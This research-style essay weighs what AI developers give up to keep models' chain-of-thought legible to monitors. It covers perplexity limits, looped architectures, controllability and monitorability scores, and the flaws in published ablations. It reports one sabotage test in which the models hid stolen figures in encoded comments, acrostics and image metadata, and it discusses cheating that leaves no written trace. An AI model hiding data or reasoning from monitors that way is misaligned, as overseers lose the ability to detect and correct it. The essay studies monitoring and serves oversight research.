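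Limiting perplexity would sacrifice more capability than any other way of preserving written reasoning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would forgo all the capability that better pretraining would have added in the meantime. The limit might also fail to preserve written reasoning. As Barlark summarizes draganover's argument, stopping the growth of silent reasoning probably requires stopping improvements in perplexity, but that would not be enough, because changes in architecture can improve silent reasoning on their own.

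Competition makes it harder for a developer to avoid looping. If looping turns out to raise scores by several points at equal computation, a developer that avoids it has to make up the difference elsewhere, and Z.ai has shown that a company can add it to a finished model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reportedly discussed the technique too, according to Mynet.

### Where written reasoning still pays

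For now, models gain a great deal from writing out their reasoning. OpenAI says one weakness of perplexity is that it misses the "drastic increase in capabilities" from chain-of-thought reasoning. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4, but thezvi points out that the two had similar perplexities. Most of OpenAI's progress between them must then have come from post-training, above all from the switch to reasoning models.

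The comparison is flawed because, between those models, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. The newer scheme has a larger vocabulary, whose tokens tend to cover more text and are harder to guess, so the similar scores may hide some improvement in pretraining. thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artifact. But the gain from reasoning models was too large for such a correction to account for. The trend has since changed, with perplexity falling quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

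Extra depth also competes with written reasoning for compute. With the same compute, a model that runs all its layers twice for each token can generate only about half as many tokens. Astral Codex Ten argues that some balance between the quality and number of tokens must be best, and that OpenAI evidently found it at a few loops and not a thousand. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because further ones added little, slowed training and made it less stable. Models also learn to reason in words from the enormous amount of human reasoning in their training text, and no similar record exists for reasoning in long chains of internal vectors.

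The looped models on the market still reason in writing. According to kv.by, GLM-5.4 tends to reason and check itself at such length that it sometimes delays its work. Raschka describes Astra as a reasoning model that still produces a chain of thought. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning between requests, which suggests that the text is useful to it, though that setup also gave it other advantages.

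If the horizon estimate of 25 minutes is right, models still need written reasoning for tasks that take a person several hours, unless they can divide those tasks into short pieces and do each one silently. If they can, a monitor would see the result of each piece but not the reasoning behind it. A simple decision to cheat might then leave no written trace, although a plan that needs long calculation still would.

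Writing out more reasoning doesn't help with every long task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on problems that require keeping exact track of a changing state, such as the order of a list after many swaps. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% after 19 to 31 steps. If errors were independent, 50% accuracy after 25 steps would mean getting about 97% of individual steps right, but Yiu models the risk of error as growing with the length of the chain. Training on reasoning of the best length improved accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

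On one of these tests, models that could use tools scored 76–94%, while models that reasoned only in text scored 17–42%. For such tasks, a short program is the strongest alternative to a long chain of thought. People can read the program, and a monitor can rerun it to check the result, which it can't do with a calculation inside the model's layers.

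## Why the published estimates are few and hard to compare

DeepSeek and Mistral have described how a language rule affected their models' performance, and OpenAI has charted how a reward on the reasoning affected the performance of an experimental coding agent. None of the three stated the effect in points. Most of the numerical estimates come from outside researchers working with smaller models, and their methods differ too much for an average of the results to be meaningful.

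### What a clean test would take

A clean test takes at least two full training runs that differ only in the constraint. This would have been fairly cheap for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek estimates roughly $82,000 per run, so three runs with the language reward and three without would have cost about $490,000. Detecting a one-point gap takes 32 runs if repeated runs typically differ by a point, which would have cost about $2.6 million. A leading developer's runs are probably much more expensive today, and a second run uses GPUs that could be training the next model.

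Expense can't fully explain why so few estimates exist, because developers often test other design choices on small models and publish the results. A company that has already decided to keep its models' reasoning readable gains little from knowing exactly how much performance it gave up. Publishing the answer could also help its competitors, who would learn from a large loss how much they could gain by dropping the constraint. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts had a related worry about the looped design attributed to GPT-6 Astra. They were alarmed less by Astra than by the prospect of other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Publishing a figure for the performance that looping adds would encourage other companies to do so.

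OpenAI may already have such a figure. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that OpenAI probably stopped adding loops while more would still have helped, to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from getting much deeper than that of existing models. If so, OpenAI gave up some performance to keep more of the reasoning in writing, and it could have estimated the loss by testing an extra loop, though it hasn't confirmed that Astra is looped at all.

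Outside researchers can't run the test because they don't have the developer's training data or methods. They also rarely see the full reasoning of the leading commercial models. Even evaluators with special access may see only part of it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo Research tested Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared how often Astra mentioned being tested with the rate for the older GPT-5.5. AISI relied partly on summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing from its long simulated cyber exercises.

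Anyone can read an open-weight model's reasoning, but only after the developer has finished training the model. Researchers produced most of the existing estimates by restricting finished models or training small ones further.

### What developers disclose

Developers sometimes disclose whether they trained on the reasoning, but they don't always know. In Astra's system card, OpenAI is only "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. An automated check had earlier found that OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability, but OpenAI can't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

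Anthropic has disclosed several accidents of its own that exposed chains of thought to the reward signal. The error with Claude Mythos affected about 8% of its chains of thought. Redwood Research lists a separate error that affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. An earlier miscommunication had also exposed those of Opus 4. DeepSeek deliberately rewarded R1's reasoning and described the rewards in its paper.

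Some developers also publish scores. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI promised to report controllability alongside monitorability, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The controllability test adds instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, to ordinary benchmark questions and counts how often the model complies. The post also restated OpenAI's commitment not to put pressure on the chain of thought, although GPT-5.4 Thinking turned out to be one of the models whose reasoning OpenAI had accidentally graded.

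The controllability scores are hard to compare, even for the same model. OpenAI's system card reports that, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In AISI's test, described in the same card, the scores were 93% and 48%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored only 0.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, but on reasoning 10,000 characters long, or perhaps 2,500 tokens. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so part of the rise from 0.3% to 60.9% comes from the change in length.

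Monitorability scores are also hard to compare. When OpenAI ran Astra and Sol at medium effort, Astra was much less monitorable. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. A developer measuring how much monitorability it had kept for each point of accuracy would get very different answers from the two comparisons.

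A higher score doesn't always mean a more transparent model. On one sabotage test, a monitor that saw only actions caught Astra more often than Sol because Astra hid stolen figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used acrostics and image metadata.

None of these scores measures capability cost. The monitorability chapter of Astra's system card has about twenty figures but no estimate of how much performance OpenAI gave up by leaving the reasoning ungraded. DeepSeek and Mistral also give no such estimate for their language rewards. Li and colleagues had to guess from QwQ-32B's behaviour that Alibaba had added a language constraint.

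Davies and Bearman audited disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against four indicators. Two concern the reasoning (how natural and how faithful it is), and two concern how well monitoring works. No developer covered all four. The indicators don't include capability cost, so even a developer that covered them all would not have disclosed it by doing so.

### The main studies side by side

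The table lists the main results in a common form. "None known" means the comparison appears to rest on a single training run of each kind. In the rows about leaving the reasoning unrewarded, the comparison model is the one whose reasoning was rewarded, as the definition of capability cost requires.

| Study and constraint | Model | Compared with | Legibility gained | Effect of the constraint | Repeated runs | Computation matched |
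|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*: language reward | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Same training without the reward | Probably 14 points of language consistency at most | AIME comparable, LiveCodeBench slightly lower | None known | Training steps only |
| *Magistral*: language reward, translated problems and new prompt | Magistral Medium (size unpublished) | Earlier models without published scores | Follows the user's language closely | Performance "maintained", no figures | None known | Not shown |
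| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*: lower temperature | Llama-3.2-3B | Unconstrained training | 81 points of Ukrainian words | GSM8K −5.3 points, MATH500 −10.2 | None known | Not shown |
| *Think Natively*: language and alignment rewards | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Accuracy reward only | User's language instead of English | MMATH −8.8 points after one round | None known | No, a judge model used extra GPUs |
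| Li and colleagues: English blocked | QwQ-32B-Preview | Same model, free to switch | Removes the 4% of tokens outside Chinese | MATH500 −5.6 points, Gaokao Cloze higher | No training | Not shown |
| Wang and colleagues: one script allowed | R1 distilled models, 14B to 70B | Same models, unrestricted | A single script | Much higher on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese logic puzzles in Latin or Han script | No training | Not shown |
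| Sivakumaran and colleagues: listener reward, full method | Qwen3-14B | Correct answers only | 3 points from an AI judge | Four reasoning tests −1.0 point | None known | No, listeners used extra computation |
| Jiao and colleagues: tandem training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Ordinary GRPO | Slightly more predictable to an older copy | Competition mathematics −0.7 points | None known | No, about a fifth more training time |
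| Baker and colleagues: no reward from a monitor | OpenAI coding agent (size unpublished) | Agent rewarded for passing the monitor | Cheating stays visible | Fewer tasks solved honestly, shown only as curves | None known | Not shown |
| Anwar and colleagues: no length penalty | GPT-OSS-120B | Same model after a length penalty | 15 points of coverage | 3.9 times the tokens, GPQA accuracy about equal | None known | No, the extra tokens are the cost |
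| Guan and colleagues: smaller model, longer reasoning | OpenAI research models | Larger model with equal accuracy | Higher g-mean² | Extra inference computation, charted without a stated figure | One run per model | Matched on accuracy instead |

The estimates can't simply be averaged, because the figures in the legibility column (81 points of Ukrainian words, 3 points from an AI judge and 15 points of coverage) have no common scale. A loss of one accuracy point may have come with a large gain in legibility in one study and almost none in another. The studies also have flaws that bias their estimates in different directions.

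### Which way the flaws push

If the baseline model has already learned to write readably, the estimate will be too low, because both models will lack any capability lost in learning to do so. DeepSeek's ablation has this flaw. Measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that such a baseline rarely mixes languages. On MATH500 in English, the language of both benchmarks in the ablation, R1 and two of its distilled models never switched language. In Chinese, the distilled models wrote about 0.3% of their tokens in another language. None of these was the exact model used in the ablation, and DeepSeek did see mixing increase with further training.

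Accidental grading could similarly shrink an estimate of how much capability a model loses when its reasoning goes unrewarded. If the supposedly ungraded model also received some reward for its reasoning, the two models would differ less than they should. Before OpenAI found the accidental grading, a researcher there could have chosen GPT-5.4 Thinking as the ungraded model in good faith.

Adding new data or prompts along with a constraint usually makes the capability loss look too small, because extra training on relevant problems tends to raise scores. Even if Mistral had published scores from before and after it added its language reward, readers could not have separated the reward's effect from that of the translated problems and new prompt introduced with it.

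Differences in a model's skill across languages can bias the estimate either way. The Ukrainian experiment overstates how much readability reduces capability, because Llama was much better at mathematics in English. The results of Wang and colleagues understate the reduction so much that the constraint appears to help. Making models reason in Latin script about Hindi logic puzzles raised accuracy by a relative 44% to 115%. Restricting them to the script of the question gave the lowest accuracy for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

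Small models also distort the estimates in both directions. They tend to be weak in languages other than English, which exaggerates how much a language rule reduces capability. They may also be too weak, or trained too briefly, to develop a useful private shorthand, which makes a readability rule seem less harmful to capability than it would be for a leading model. Jiao and colleagues' 200-step experiment probably has the second problem.

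Small benchmarks make estimates noisier without biasing them, but researchers can introduce a bias by treating "no significant difference" as "no loss". Leaked test questions make the capability loss look too small, because a model can recall a memorized answer whatever language it has to reason in. In mathematics alone, DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its pretraining data because they overlapped with test questions. DeepSeek acknowledges that its method misses paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may be affected. If so, R1's near-perfect score on MATH500 is particularly suspect, since those problems have been public since 2021.

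Unequal tuning biases the comparison toward whichever model was tuned more carefully. Researchers who propose a gentler constraint have a reason to tune it well, which can make the loss in capability look too small. Anwar and colleagues' mutual-information reward, for example, lost little accuracy only after careful tuning. Blocking English in QwQ after training overstates the loss, because the model had no chance to adapt.

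The method of choosing each token during testing can also affect the results. Li and colleagues always took the most probable token. DeepSeek advises against this for long reasoning because it makes models repeat themselves more and makes scores vary considerably between checkpoints. Contrary to DeepSeek's account, R1 switched languages in more of Li and colleagues' tests than R1-Zero did, and they suspect their token selection method is the reason. It is unclear whether the method raised or lowered their estimate of the capability lost.

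Finally, if a constrained model gets more computation, its measured capability loss will be too small. Sivakumaran and colleagues' listener method has this problem. Several studies have flaws that bias their estimates in opposite directions. *Think Natively*, for example, probably overstates the loss because of language skill and understates it because of the judge's extra computation. Nobody can correct the overall estimate without knowing the size of each effect.

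### How DeepSeek's result changed in citation

DeepSeek's first report on R1, in January 2025, described its ablation of the language reward in one sentence. The reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance", as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The sentence appeared in the account of R1's own training and didn't name a model or benchmark, so readers took it to be about R1. DeepSeek published the details that September, with the *Nature* version. The loss was in a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, and only on programming problems.

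By then, other papers had restated the sentence in stronger terms. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) reported "trade-offs in reasoning performance", without the word "slight". *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) called the reward "RL prompts" and placed its account of the loss directly between R1-Zero's AIME score of 86.7% and the finished R1's score of 79.8%.

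Those two scores are not directly comparable, because R1-Zero's 86.7% came from a majority vote over many answers to each problem, while R1's 79.8% was the average score of single answers. The paper reports that R1-Zero scored 71.0% without voting, so R1 was 8.8 points better on the same measure, not 7 points worse. Even this difference doesn't measure the reward's effect, because the two models differ in too many other ways.

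Research on language mixing then used the result as a starting point. Wang and colleagues cited DeepSeek's "drop in performance" as a sign that mixing may help, and treated it as contradicting a study by Xie and colleagues in which unmixed answers to logic puzzles were more accurate. Li and colleagues wrote in their abstract that discouraging mixing in DeepSeek-R1 "was found to degrade accuracy". The Wang and Li papers first appeared before DeepSeek released the details, so neither team could have known that the ablation used a different model. Li and colleagues ran their own experiments in mathematics, where DeepSeek had found no clear loss.

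*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), a more careful paper from the same period, pointed out that DeepSeek had not measured how far its models' language drifted or in which direction. The later supplement charted language consistency for the small model, which shows how far its language drifted but not in which direction.

The looser version persisted even after the details appeared. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, published in October 2026, still presents the degradation as an effect of the reward in R1's own training. DeepSeek is partly responsible, because the supplement reports comparable mathematics scores and then immediately summarizes the ablation as a slight loss of "model performance" in general. Someone reading several of these papers might count five or six reports of a loss that all come from the same pair of training runs.

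### Do many weak tests add up?

The flaws in these studies don't make them worthless. If errors are independent, averaging reduces them. Ten tests that each have a standard error of 2 points give an average with a standard error of about 0.6. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the tests share. If $s$ is the standard error of each test, $k$ the number of tests and $b$ the shared bias, the typical error of the average is

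$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{k} + b^2}$$

If ten tests share a bias of 2 points, their average has an error of about 2.1 points, slightly more than the 2 points of a single unbiased test.

The studies probably share some biases. Nearly all the experiments start from models that had already learned to write readable text, and most train them only briefly by a leading developer's standards. Both flaws make the loss of capability look too small. Differences in language skill often make it look too large, but only in studies that impose a language.

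The small losses that Jiao et al. and Sivakumaran et al. found are still useful evidence. The two teams used different methods and models, and both compared their results with those from training for correct answers alone. Together, the results suggest that a mild constraint on a small, already readable model lowers accuracy by a point or two at most. They are much weaker evidence about a model that has had months of reinforcement learning and developed its own vocabulary.

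Selective publication is another concern. A team that proposes a gentle constraint has more reason to publish if the capability loss is small, while a paper arguing that language mixing helps reasoning is more interesting if the loss is large. Teams can skew the published estimates without dishonesty, simply by choosing which experiments to write up.

### Adding cost to the reporting proposals

The Frontier Model Forum recommends standard monitorability evaluations and reporting the results in model cards "as appropriate". Guan and colleagues laid some of the groundwork in April 2026 by releasing most of the datasets in OpenAI's evaluation suite and code for calculating g-mean². OpenAI used the same suite for Astra, and other developers could now report the legibility side of the trade-off in the same units.

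The Forum doesn't ask for estimates of the effect on capability, but developers can't follow its advice without them. A developer that rejects a change because it would raise capability slightly and make the reasoning much less legible must already have estimated both effects. Publishing those estimates would take no new training runs. OpenAI has also promised in Astra's system card not to accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' alignment generalizes. It would need similar estimates to decide how to stay within that limit.

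According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company already evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. Plotting those scores next to benchmark results from the same checkpoints would show whether capability and monitorability moved in opposite directions. It wouldn't isolate the effect of a legibility constraint, because successive checkpoints differ in many other ways.

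A published estimate would be most useful if it included the constraint, the model's size, the baseline, the computation each model used and the number of runs. A small ablation would be fine if the developer labelled it as one. If DeepSeek's original sentence had included the words "in a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, on programming problems", readers could have avoided much of the later confusion.

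Architecture should be reported separately, since a readability ablation can't measure what a developer gives up by avoiding designs that reason silently. Redwood Research has proposed that companies share how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, also from Redwood, adapts a measure by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind to estimate how much reasoning a model can do in sequence without putting it into words. If developers published this number, readers could at least tell when two reported estimates came from models that differ greatly in how much they need written reasoning.

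Reporting wouldn't remove the commercial reasons for secrecy, and outsiders would struggle to check the figures. The Forum declines to recommend publishing raw chains of thought, because public exposure might push developers to clean them up. Davies and Bearman propose giving third parties access instead. In one small precedent for outside review, OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its analysis of accidental grading. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI revised the draft to address the most important criticisms.

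A reviewer could check how much capability a model loses under a legibility constraint and publish only a range, which would reveal less to rivals. But the developer would have to consent, and a developer whose model loses a lot has the most reason to refuse.
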